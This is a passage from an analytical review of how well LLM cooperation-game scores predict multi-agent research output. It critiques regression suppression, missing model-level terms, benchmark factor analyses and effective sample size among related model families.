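This pattern is typical of suppression. When two predictors carry almost the same information, a regression can estimate their combined effect fairly well but not each one's share. A model that extracts one unit more in both games has a predicted quality 0.651 − 0.520 = 0.131 higher. Many other pairs of coefficients, such as +0.30 and −0.17, would give nearly the same prediction for such a model. The regression can separate the two effects only by using models that behave differently in the two games, and it has few of these if the scores are closely correlated.

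The sign of the sanctioned coefficient may also be misleading. Suppose the two extraction scores correlate 0.95 and the other predictors stay fixed. A model one unit higher on sanctioned extraction would then be, on average, 0.95 units higher on ordinary extraction too, and the predicted change in quality is

−0.520 + 0.95 × 0.651 = +0.10

Extraction under sanctions has a large negative coefficient when the regression also includes the ordinary extraction score. If the ordinary score were left out, extraction under sanctions would predict better reports, as long as the correlation between the two scores is above 0.80.

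In April, Kumar and colleagues attributed the contrast to sensitivity to institutions, arguing that models that keep taking tokens even though others can punish them produce worse work. But in the October results the coefficient for completeness is +0.311, so the same models would produce more complete reports. The combined effect is easier to trust, and it does not favor cooperation. Models that take more in both games have higher predicted quality and completeness, and slightly lower accuracy. Kumar and colleagues suggested in April that models that take more may simply produce more output at each stage, which seems plausible.

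Estimating both levels together can let the quality of a model's reports influence the estimate of its disposition in the games, which is supposed to predict that quality. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues ran a two-stage version in which they estimated the dispositions from the games alone, then used 25 random draws from those estimates to predict the report scores.

| Coefficient for quality | Estimated together | Two stages |
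|---|---|---|
| Common-pool extraction | +0.651 | +0.418 |
| Common-pool extraction with sanctions | −0.520 | −0.261 |
| Sum of the two | +0.131 | +0.157 |
| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.162 | −0.129 |

The study reports that the signs, sizes and significance of the coefficients hold with three exceptions, and that little information leaks backward from the reports. But one of the two large coefficients falls by a third and the other by half, while their sum barely changes. The share of variance in quality that the regression explains also falls, from 0.533 to 0.405. Part of the decline may come from random draws rather than leakage. The draws add a little noise to each game score, which can exceed the difference between two nearly equal scores.

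### Why a better exam score predicts worse reports

In the table, MMLU-Pro has negative coefficients for report quality and completeness, which Kumar and colleagues called a probable suppression effect in April. The coefficients don't show that knowledge harms research. Across the 41 models, MMLU-Pro correlates 0.70 with log size and 0.56 with both IFEval and MATH-500. Its coefficients compare models that differ in MMLU-Pro but match on those three measures and all six game scores, and few such pairs exist.

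The controls make more sense when taken together. A model one standard deviation higher on each of MMLU-Pro, IFEval, MATH-500 and log size has a predicted quality 0.055 higher and a predicted completeness 0.093 higher. Higher capability therefore predicts better reports, as expected.

The individual controls are harder to defend as an adjustment for general capability (g). The regression can give each benchmark any weight, including a negative one, so it removes the mixture of benchmarks that best fits these reports, which need not be g. It also removes the other five games. A game coefficient that remains clearly different from zero shows that the game score adds something to this particular mixture, which is a weaker finding than evidence of a disposition separate from g.

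Kumar and colleagues are more careful in the methods section than in the abstract. They point out that game scores are constant for each model, that a hidden capability factor could drive both game behaviour and report quality, and that their results therefore show predictive association rather than causation. That caveat applies to the claim that disposition is "not reducible".

### The missing model-level term

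The error in the upper-level equation is independent for every combination of model and condition. Neither the printed equation nor the full table of coefficients includes a term for the model itself or its family. Kumar and colleagues do include such terms in their separate regression on game behaviour, which predicts how close each choice is to the best outcome for the group. The same term in the report regression would be

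score = α + β × θ_i + γ × x_k + δ × b_i + u_i + error_ik

where u_i is whatever makes model i's reports consistently better or worse than its game and benchmark scores predict. A model might be unusually good at writing abstracts or at using the file tools, for example. That advantage would appear in every condition.

Without u_i, the regression treats repeated observations of the same model as independent. It has 3,473 observations, but each game score takes only 41 different values, and 11 predictors vary only between models. The published 95% intervals are therefore too narrow. With an average of about 85 conditions per model, the correct intervals would be about three times as wide if 10% of the leftover variance came from stable differences between models, and about five times as wide if 30% did.

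The O-Ring coefficients for quality and completeness would probably remain negative with wider intervals. Even at five times the width, the intervals would run from about −0.23 to −0.09 for quality and from about −0.34 to −0.12 for completeness. The O-Ring interval for accuracy would narrowly exclude zero at three times the width but include it at five. The weakest-link intervals for accuracy and quality would both include zero at three times the width.

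The missing term also distorts how much each model counts. A small Granite model from IBM contributes 179 conditions and Gemma 4 31B only six, so the Granite model has about 30 times the weight. With u_i in the equation, each extra condition for the same model would add less weight than the one before.

The two versions of the paper show how misleading the narrow intervals can be. The April regression used 34 models because Qwen3.5-4B could not reliably give valid answers in the sanctioned game.

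| Coefficient (95% interval) | April, 34 models | October, 41 models |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort, quality | +0.091 (0.060 to 0.122) | −0.039 (−0.065 to −0.013) |
| Weakest-link effort, completeness | +0.150 (0.079 to 0.218) | −0.096 (−0.146 to −0.045) |
| Extraction with sanctions, completeness | −0.578 (−0.731 to −0.425) | +0.311 (0.199 to 0.419) |
| O-Ring withdrawal, quality | −0.146 (−0.166 to −0.126) | −0.162 (−0.176 to −0.148) |
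| O-Ring withdrawal, completeness | −0.216 (−0.256 to −0.174) | −0.232 (−0.254 to −0.210) |

In the first three rows the sign reversed and the old and new intervals do not overlap, while the O-Ring results hardly changed. The October version has seven more models, more than twice as many conditions and MATH-500 as an additional control, so it is not clear which change caused the reversals. But intervals that exclude the estimates from a slightly larger study six months later are not a good guide to uncertainty.

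A term for model family would also matter, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that cooperation rates depended mainly on the developer. If Alibaba's training gives its 15 Qwen models both a typical way of playing games and a typical way of writing reports, a regression without this term would show a link between the two even if neither affects the other.

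### Whether the report scores measure teamwork

Increasing the budget twentyfold made almost no difference to any of the three scores, although a shared, limited resource is supposed to link the games to the research project. The budget probably mattered little because most teams seldom came close to running out, so they had little occasion to show restraint or greed. Based on token counts and the prices in the April version, the median model spent about $0.20 per run, and only two models, both Qwen3.6, averaged more than the smallest budget of $0.50.

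The teams also interacted mostly by reading and writing shared files, and only occasionally sent messages or asked for more work. The project therefore resembled a relay, in which each team depends on the quality of what it receives. This takes some cooperative skill, such as writing a data description that the next team can use, but a model that is good at data analysis and report writing will do well whatever its disposition.

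Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a model's behaviour in the games is reflected in how its teammates talk. They counted cooperative and self-interested terms in team discussions, such as words for joint action, giving credit and competing. After correction for multiple tests, how close a model came to the best group outcome in the games did not significantly predict the use of terms in any category. Word counts are a crude measure, and polite language need not mean much, but the study found no sign here that the disposition seen in the games carries over to the teams.

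Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also scored 1,239 of the conditions, and its ratings agreed reasonably well with those of the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, on quality (correlation 0.88) and completeness (0.83), but less well on accuracy (0.59). The paper also compares the judge with human ratings of 50 reports. The two models could still share a preference for long, tidy reports, which would favour models that produce a lot of text. Accuracy is the outcome least open to this problem because the judge has the true answers, and it is also the outcome most weakly associated with the game scores, with no coefficient larger than 0.065 in absolute value.

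The effect of disposition also depends on the kind of work. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) used prompts to make agents more or less agreeable. Less agreeable agents did worse in open-ended research collaboration and in bargaining, but reached nearly as many milestones in coding tasks. Disposition could therefore plausibly affect research reports, although Kumar and colleagues' project mixes open-ended writing with a good deal of coding.

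The smallest team in the experiment has two agents, so the results cannot separate the quality of teamwork from that of individual work. A direct test would be to give a single agent running each model the same project and budget, and check whether performance in the games predicts the difference between the team's score and the solo score.

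## Factor analyses of language model benchmarks

Kumar and colleagues controlled for capability with five measures, weighted by regression. A factor model would estimate general capability (g) and any shared cooperative ability from the same scores, but it needs several tests of each kind on the same models. Researchers have mostly fitted factor models to public leaderboards, which rank models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They usually find one dominant factor but disagree about what it is, and hardly any of their analyses include a test of social ability.

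### The first factor models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large benchmark suite. The tasks correlated 0.56 on average. The solution that best balanced fit against simplicity had three factors, which Burnell and colleagues interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict the next word of a text). The factors together explained 82% of the variance.

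The fit was poor, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. The usual standards for a good fit are a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06. The poor fit is not surprising, because the analysis had to estimate 81 loadings from 29 language models. A Bayesian method better suited to small samples produced similar groups of tasks.

Comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and reasoning and language modelling correlated 0.22. If a single general factor, g, explained these correlations, it would account for 0.51 × 0.43 / 0.22, or nearly 100%, of the variance in comprehension, so g and comprehension would be the same factor. But the 95% interval for the 0.22 correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53, so 29 models are too few to settle the question.

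BBQ, a test of social bias, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, both loaded about 1.0 on the reasoning factor, so a benchmark with a social purpose, such as measuring cooperation, may be grouped with mathematics problems. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated 0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with language modelling. Only eight of the 29 models had this training, and five of those came from OpenAI's InstructGPT series, so the difference may partly reflect one developer's methods.

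Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models. They started with results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates. They expected 12 tests to reflect four abilities under one g, but two of the abilities had negative variances in this higher-order model. After exploring the data, they settled on a bifactor model with g and one specific factor, shared by the knowledge and reading tests. They also allowed three pairs of tests, such as European and American history, to correlate for reasons outside the factors. This model had a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089.

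g explained 65.6% of the variance in the 12 tests, compared with 40% to 50% in human intelligence testing. Ilić and Gignac report an omega hierarchical of 0.94, which seems too high. Given the correlations they publish, the sum of 12 standardised scores has a variance of about 108. Loadings that explain 65.6% of the variance in the tests can contribute at most 12² × 0.656, or about 94, to that total. The general share is then at most 0.87, which is still a strong general factor.

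Some of that strength probably comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and none of the 12 required a model to deal with anyone else. One of the nine combined questions on international law, business ethics and philosophy. It correlated 0.98 with the health questions, so knowing the right answers about ethics in an exam was almost indistinguishable from knowing medical facts.

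### Whether the general factor is just model size

Ilić and Gignac found that larger models tended to score higher on g, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between g and parameter count. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Othniel Kearns argues that this link is the main thing to explain, and that the general factor is "best explained as a proxy for model scale".

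Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. The lowest was 0.11, between judging statements about sports and working out who is lying, and the highest was 0.93, between two tasks about looking up the attributes of listed objects. Kearns then predicted each subtask score from the logarithm of parameter count, using an S-shaped curve. The average correlation between the residuals was 0.48.

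An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the five factors explained together. Model size predicted 47% of the differences between models on that factor. This is a strong relationship, but it leaves about half of the factor unexplained. The fall in the average correlation fits the same picture. If a typical subtask loads 0.8 on g and size explains 47% of g, then removing size should leave a correlation of

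(0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.48

which is what Kearns observed.

In the thesis's second argument, Kearns added language model size to the factor model and transformed the scores to log-odds. Three large factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance, replaced the dominant one. The transformation without size gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size did little. All three factors still rose with size, so they may well share a general factor that Kearns did not look for.

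Kearns also tested how well different capability estimates predicted scores on a held-out subtask. On the best-performing models, the average error was 3.56 for model size alone, 1.47 for the principal components of the other subtasks, and 1.16 for the thesis's own factors. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. If g were only a proxy for size, size should have predicted about as well as the other two.

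Parameter count is therefore a poor control for g in studies of cooperation. Two cooperation benchmarks that each load 0.8 on g and share nothing else would still correlate at about 0.48 after an analyst controlled for size alone. The analyst could easily mistake that correlation for a shared cooperative skill.

### Six structures compared on 4,287 models

Hardy and colleagues fitted six factor structures using answers to individual questions on the same leaderboard. The data covered more than 20,000 questions from six benchmarks: IFEval (instruction following), MMLU-Pro (knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and a mathematics test. Fitting so many questions at once was impractical, so they repeatedly drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to them, and combined the results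 from 400 draws.

They measured how well each structure reproduced the correlations and how well it predicted answers not used to fit it. For prediction they used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows medians across the draws.

| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | AUC |
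|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| g only | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Higher-order | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Correlated benchmark factors, no g | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor model because it fitted well, predicted best and was still simple enough to interpret. The choice is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. No structure reached a CFI of 0.95. Unrelated factors, which ignore every correlation between benchmarks, predicted unseen answers almost as well as the bifactor model, so the prediction results are little evidence for g. The two AUCs near 0.55 are probably a fault in estimation or scoring, because correlated factors can reproduce anything that unrelated factors can and should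 not predict so much worse.

The permutation check is more informative. It refits each model after assigning questions to benchmarks at random. Averaged over the draws, the CFI was 0.760 for g alone and 0.843 for the bifactor model, which still reached 0.797 after the shuffle. A little under half of the bifactor model's advantage over g alone came from its flexibility, and the rest depended on the real grouping of questions into benchmarks. For the bifactor model with correlated specific factors, about 86% of the advantage remained after the shuffle, so its better fit is weak evidence of how abilities are organised.

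The specific factors also differed in how reliably the questions measured them. In the bifactor model, reliability was 0.85 for g, 0.68 for instruction following and 0.62 for mathematics, but only 0.25 to 0.29 for the other four benchmarks. Once the model had accounted for g, a small sample of questions could measure little else in those four. If a cooperation benchmark were added to this set, its specific factor might be as reliable as the one for mathematics or as unreliable as the one for the mixed reasoning test, and the benchmark's name would not be enough to predict which.

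Replacing the leaderboard average with an estimate of g changed the rankings most at the top. The two rankings correlated 0.86 overall, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1% on g. About 90% stayed in the top tenth. A residual that uses a simple average of benchmarks as its proxy for general capability could therefore be misleading for the models people most want to compare.

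### A specific factor that follows training choices

To find what predicts each factor, Hardy and colleagues next regressed g and the six specific factors together on the logarithm of parameter count and on labels for how developers had trained and configured each model. The regression accounted for differences between the people who submitted models. One label marks the use of a chat template, the formatting placed around a user's message for tuned models. The coefficients below are in the units of each latent factor.

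| Factor | Ten times more parameters | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| g | +1.05 | −0.22 |
| Instruction following | −0.08 | +1.82 |
| Knowledge | +0.52 | +0.08 |
| Mathematics | +0.13 | +0.29 |
| Graduate-level science | +0.07 | −0.66 |
| Mixed reasoning | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Reasoning about stories | +0.04 | −1.03 |

The slope of g on model size was steep and stable across samples of questions, with a reliability of 0.97. Of the specific factors, only knowledge had a sizeable slope. Kearns also found that size matters a great deal for g, but both analyses use the same leaderboard, so they are not independent confirmations.

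The results for instruction following were different. A model ten times larger was no better at it after accounting for g, whereas a model with a chat template scored 1.82 units higher, the largest effect in the table. The reliability of the chat template coefficient was 0.99. Other training and adaptation methods, such as fine-tuning for a particular subject or merging several models, were associated with scores at least 0.8 units lower.

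This specific factor is reliable and predictable, but it mostly reflects a choice made after the main training run. It may also reflect how the leaderboard presented the questions, since a chat template is part of the test setup as well as a sign of tuning. The same label was associated with worse reasoning about stories, which Hardy and colleagues interpret as a possible trade-off between following instructions and flexible reasoning. The reliability of that coefficient was only 0.47, so the trade-off is uncertain.

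### Two batteries that reach further

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyses the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. One general factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. The paper then introduces *NeuroCognition*, a benchmark based on clinical tests of thinking. Its three tests are meant to measure something other than this general factor: pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning.

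The average score on the new tests correlated 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. An image version of the pattern puzzles correlated only 0.09, but this is weak evidence of a separate ability, because with ten models at most, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.7. The factor analysis left out the new tests because it required benchmarks with results for more than 100 models. Cooperation benchmarks have the same problem, since the comparisons discussed earlier covered 5 to 41 models.

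*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang et al., 2026) comes closer to measuring social ability. It tests 54 open-weight models from 23 families on text versions of 13 psychology experiments, grouped into working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, metacognition and social reasoning. Both social tasks test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. In one, the model reads a story and says where a character who has missed a change will look for an object. Models were right 77% of the time and people 98%. In the other, the model answers questions about nested mental states, such as what one person thinks another knows, up to seven levels deep.

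The 13 scores shared two dimensions, the first of which was closely tied to model size. Hou and colleagues then tested whether the five task groups added any information beyond the first dimension. They left out one model family at a time and predicted its score on each task from the first dimension of the other 12 tasks. They repeated the prediction with one more input, the family's average score on the other tasks in the same group, with the first dimension removed. If theory of mind were a distinct ability, a family's leftover score on nested mental states should help predict its score on false beliefs.

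Finally, they compared the five groups with all 600,600 ways of dividing the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes. The psychological groups had no reliable advantage over random ones, so labels from human psychology are a weak guide to which language model scores correlate. The comparison tested all five groups together, so it doesn't rule out a separate social ability. With only two social tasks, a bifactor model could not show whether one exists either.

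### The missing cooperation tasks

No bifactor, higher-order or item-response model of language model scores seems to include both capability tests and interactive cooperation or negotiation. Of the factor analyses above, only *CogBattery* includes social reasoning tasks, and in these the language models answer questions about characters without interacting with a partner. Hou and colleagues list a 2025 study by Momentè and colleagues that combines cognitive tests, games and benchmarks, but it covers nine language models and reports rank correlations.

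Among studies of language models that play cooperation games, Kumar and colleagues come closest to this kind of factor analysis. But they treated the latent dispositions from their six games as separate predictors and did not include a factor shared across the games or one shared across the capability benchmarks.

The closest latent-ability analysis of cooperation data, *Beyond the High Score* (Tesic, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), covers agents other than language models. It uses results from the Melting Pot contest, in which teams submitted agents to play cooperative and competitive games in simulated worlds. Its method, called measurement layouts, starts from labels for the abilities that each scenario demands, such as following a convention. It then infers each agent's level of each ability from its performance across the scenarios.

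The inferred abilities predicted results in scenarios that the analysis had not used. They did not always match the contest ranking. Some lower-scoring agents had stronger cooperative abilities, and the top entries tended to do best in scenarios that demanded little cooperation. A total score can therefore hide a separate profile of cooperative abilities. However, these agents play games rather than take exams, so the analysis cannot show whether such abilities are separate from g in language models. The analysis also depends on correct labels, as does the evidence that Smith and colleagues drew from their tagged Concordia scenarios.

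### What a cooperation-specific factor could record

If researchers ran three cooperation benchmarks and a broad set of capability tests on enough language models, a bifactor model might find a specific factor for cooperation. That factor could reflect a shared skill, such as predicting what a partner will do, but it could also result from a training recipe.

In the earlier worked example, each cooperation test loaded 0.35 on the specific factor, which explained 12% of each test's variance. Now suppose the tests share no skill beyond g, but half of the models have had training that encourages compromise, and that this raises each cooperation score by 0.7 standard deviations at any level of g. A yes-or-no difference that splits the models evenly contributes a variance of

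0.7² / 4 = 0.12

to each test. The specific factor would again have loadings of 0.35, and its omega coefficients would be the same. Scrambling the benchmarks would not expose the problem, because the training really does affect the cooperation tests and leaves the others alone.

The gap in cooperation rates between Anthropic's leading models and OpenAI's newest small ones, described earlier, is large enough that a battery with several social dilemmas could realistically produce a strong specific factor that mainly separated the two companies' models. That factor would largely measure the disposition to cooperate, and could be a poor guide to which models are able to cooperate when they try.

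Instruction-following ability could also be mistaken for cooperative skill. Text-based games require a model to read rules, stay in a role and reply in a set format, and a well-tuned model may do all of this better than a less well-tuned model with the same g. If the battery had no tests of instruction following, the cooperation factor would include that ability. Adding IFEval as a separate group would only partly solve this, unless the analyst also let the cooperation tests load on the instruction-following factor.

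A training recipe can also teach a skill, so a factor linked to training is not necessarily spurious. For example, practice at negotiation could make a model better at finding deals that suit both sides, which would appear in the data as a training effect. Researchers could use Hardy and colleagues' regression to test whether a cooperation factor varies with model size, developer or type of tuning. To find out whether training changed what models can do or only what they tend to do, they would need cooperation tests that separate skill from disposition before they fit the factor model.

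## Errors that arise with few models from related families

Tests that separate skill from disposition would still need to be run on enough models. The comparisons of cooperation with capability described so far cover between 5 and 41 models, many of them closely related. With so few models, every correlation is imprecise. Relatedness among the models reduces precision further and can produce a factor that looks like cooperation.

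### Sampling error alone

Even if every model were unrelated to the rest, a correlation from a few models could be far from the value that a large set would give. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95% interval. It converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3 − k), where n is the number of models and k the number of control variables. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives the interval for r.

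*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports a correlation of 0.16 between teamwork and Arena ratings across eight models, with no control variables. The standard error on the Fisher z scale is 1/√5, or 0.45, which gives a 95% interval for the correlation of −0.61 to 0.78. Eight models are too few to support the paper's conclusion that capability does not predict cooperation.

Suppose a cooperation score and an outcome have a partial correlation of 0.3 across 41 models, after five capability controls like those Kumar and colleagues used. The standard error on the Fisher z scale is 1/√33, or 0.17, which gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.57 for the correlation. The correlation would just miss conventional significance even if the 41 models were independent.

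### How relatedness shrinks a sample

Suppose n models come from families of m models each, and the scores of any two models in a family correlate ρ. If each score has a variance of 1, the sum of a family's scores has a variance of m, plus ρ for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of relatives. That comes to m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ), compared with m for unrelated models. Relatedness therefore multiplies the variance of an average score by the factor in brackets, and the sample is worth only

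effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. When ρ is 0, every model counts fully. When ρ is 1, the effective number is the number of families.

Kumar and colleagues count 12 families among their 41 models, about 3.4 models per family. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number of models is 41/2.21, or about 19. Using 19 instead of 41 widens the interval for the partial correlation of 0.3, which then runs from about −0.29 to 0.72.

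For a correlation, ρ is the product of the two measures' within-family correlations, because models from the same family distort the result only if they are similar on both measures. A product of 0.5 requires strong similarity, such as a within-family correlation of about 0.7 on each measure. If each correlation were 0.5, the product would be 0.25 and the 41 models would count as about 26 independent models.

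Testing more models from the same families helps little. As m grows, the effective number of models approaches the number of families divided by ρ. With ρ at 0.5, 12 families can never provide more information than 24 independent models, even if each developer released hundreds.

Uneven family sizes lower the effective number of models further, because m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared family sizes divided by n, which gives large families extra weight. Three of the 12 families are generations of Qwen and two are generations of Google's Gemma, so the 41 models come from only nine developers, and 15 of them are Qwen models. If each developer counted as one family, the effective number at ρ = 0.5 would be below 10 even with the other 26 models spread evenly over eight developers, and the interval would run from about −0.85 to 0.95. Grouping by developer is probably too pessimistic,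 since the smallest Qwen3 model and a much larger Qwen3.6 model are unlikely to be as alike as two models from one generation.

Relatedness also limits how many predictors a regression can include. The regression of Kumar and colleagues has 11 predictors that differ only between models, which with the intercept require 12 coefficients. If families are the independent units, there are 12 data points, and 12 coefficients will normally fit 12 points perfectly whatever their values, leaving no way to estimate error. If the nine developers are the units, there are fewer data points than coefficients.

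### How alike relatives are

The right value of ρ depends on what a test measures. Published results allow rough estimates for three measures. Two come from *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025), in which 15 models answered a 30-question moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters. Moral robustness is how consistently a model playing one character answers the same question over ten tries. Moral susceptibility is how much its answers change from one character to another. The third is the cooperation rate of the 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

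| Measure | Models | Families | Variance that family accounts for | Within-family correlation | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral robustness (log scale) | 15 | 6 | 96% | 0.95 | 5 |
| Moral susceptibility | 15 | 6 | 54% | 0.32 | 9 |
| Cooperation rate | 25 | 7 | 40% | 0.23 | 12 |

(The effective numbers apply to averages. For a correlation between two measures they would usually be higher.)

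For moral robustness, 15 models carry about as much information as five. Costa and colleagues attribute this to post-training, when developers shape how a model behaves after the main training run. They found no effect of model size on robustness.

The other two family effects are less certain, because even random labels explain some variance. Sorting 15 models at random into these six groups would explain 36% of the variance on average, and the 54% for susceptibility is not significantly higher (p = 0.14). For cooperation rates, random labels would explain 25%, and a standard analysis of variance on the 25 published rates gives p ≈ 0.12. The claim that developer identity is the dominant predictor of cooperation therefore needs some caution, especially as the paper supports it with a table of averages for each developer, which does not compare the effect of developer with that of size or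 generation. A developer effect on cooperation is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

### Relatives under different names

Many entries on open leaderboards are versions of a few base models that have been further trained, merged with other models, or compressed. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication, which makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the factor structure towards the families with the most entries. In their breakdown of leaderboard scores, the contributor behind an entry accounted for about 9% of the variance, more than the model's architecture or type of tuning. They warn that the contributor label also reflects things like missing documentation, so it does not isolate the effect of any one person's work.

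Sorting models by developer does not capture all of the dependence either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. Agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture.

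More accurate models also agreed more, even when their developers and architectures differed. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong answers, but some models seem to have hidden ties. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, one from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. An analysis that treats companies as independent would count those two models as separate evidence.

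A benchmark's design can also make related models' scores more alike. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, used models from five developers to select its questions, which can lower the scores of those models and their relatives. It checked for this by rescoring each family on questions selected without that family. Meta's models gained 0.12 relative to other models on a grammar scale where 1 is perfect, and DeepSeek's and xAI's each gained 0.07. The gains remained when it excluded the models used for selection. A cooperation benchmark that kept only the scenarios that one company's model failed could make all of that company's models look uncooperative.

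### How a family becomes a cooperation factor

A developer's training style can produce a cooperation factor, as the training recipe described earlier can. If training style explains 40% of the variance left after accounting for general capability (g) on each of three social tests, and ranks the developers the same way on each, the tests load √0.40, or 0.63, on a shared factor even if they have no skill in common. In that case, the tests' residuals would not correlate among models from the same developer.

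If a skill varies from model to model, scores on the tests that measure it should also correlate within families, so checking for those correlations is useful. With two or three models per family, this check has little statistical power. It would also miss a real skill that a developer teaches equally to all its models.

The best example of a family factor comes from ordinary capability benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of recent benchmarks. The first component captured about half of the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was only marginally larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It had positive weights on agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights on video understanding and advanced mathematics.

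A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as characteristic of Claude. The five models with the highest scores on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The differences between models came largely from the two companies' priorities, although someone who saw only the weights might have named the component "agentic skill", which is a fair description of the tests. The method may have exaggerated the pattern, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five nearest neighbours in the data. If these were often models from the same company, this would have made related models look more alike.

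Epoch AI's follow-up, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found that Claude's advantage in software engineering had lasted through most generations. Its gap in mathematics may be narrowing, since the math scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index. The content of such a component can therefore change as companies' priorities change.

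Epoch AI's analysis also considers two explanations for g: a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives all scores, and a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. Both would produce a strong first component, but the analyst thought the Claude component was slight evidence for the contingent world. In that world, a cooperation benchmark might correlate with g only because the companies that invest most in mathematics and programming also invest in teamwork.

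Family factors probably affect social tests more than exams. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 18 models and concluded that core reasoning was converging, while traits shaped by alignment training, such as sycophancy, varied sharply between developers.

But some families are more uniform than others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* also analysed the reasoning that models wrote during games. Anthropic's models formed a tight group, while OpenAI's were scattered, with GPT-4o Mini closer to Claude Haiku and Gemini models than to GPT-5 Nano. Texts from different developers were on average 1.33 times as far apart as texts from the same developer. Removing Anthropic reduced this ratio to 1.0, so that one family had produced the whole developer effect. Using a single value of ρ for all families is therefore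 a simplification.

### Factor analysis on a few dozen models

Textbooks often give 50 cases as the minimum for factor analysis. In a simulation study, *Exploratory Factor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes* (2009), de Winter, Dodou and Wieringa found that far fewer can be enough when loadings are high, there are few factors and each factor has many tests. These conditions suit g, which typically loads highly on many benchmarks, but not a cooperation factor with three tests and low loadings.

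In the earlier worked example, each cooperation test loaded 0.35 on the specific factor, so the tests have partial correlations of about 0.25 with one another after controlling for g. With 41 independent models, each partial correlation has a standard error of about 0.16, so it has roughly a 6% chance of coming out negative. The formula for the specific loadings takes the square root of a ratio of the three correlations, which is impossible if one or all three are negative. This would happen in about 15% of samples of 41 independent models, and in about a third of samples with an effective size of 19, even though the factor is real.

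Noise can also produce factors when there are many measures and few models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports a component analysis of 25 models, using five behavioural measures for each game, up to 190 in all. The first two components, which the paper links to prosociality and strategic competence, explain 24.8% and 10.1% of the variance. But with 190 columns of random numbers for 25 models, the largest component would explain about 8%, and more if measures from the same game overlap, as they probably do here. The second component may therefore be mostly noise.

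Hou and colleagues handled this more carefully in *CogBattery*, repeating their component analysis on the averages of the 23 families and again finding two dimensions. The first dimension's correlation with log model size was 0.80 across all models and 0.84 within families that had several models, so differences between developers cannot explain it.

The second factor was less stable. Hou and colleagues resampled whole model families 2,000 times and measured how closely the second factor's loadings matched the original ones, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The median was 0.94, but the 95% interval ran from 0.42 to 0.995, so in some samples the second factor was largely a different one. The meaning of a cooperation factor this weak would depend on which developers happened to be in the study.

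### Which models researchers test, and when they came out

As the teamwork scores of Wu and colleagues showed, a correlation with capability also depends on how widely the tested models differ. If a cooperation score correlates 0.9 with g across a broad set of models, and researchers then test only models whose spread in g is a third as wide, the correlation becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.3 / √(0.19 + 0.09) = 0.57

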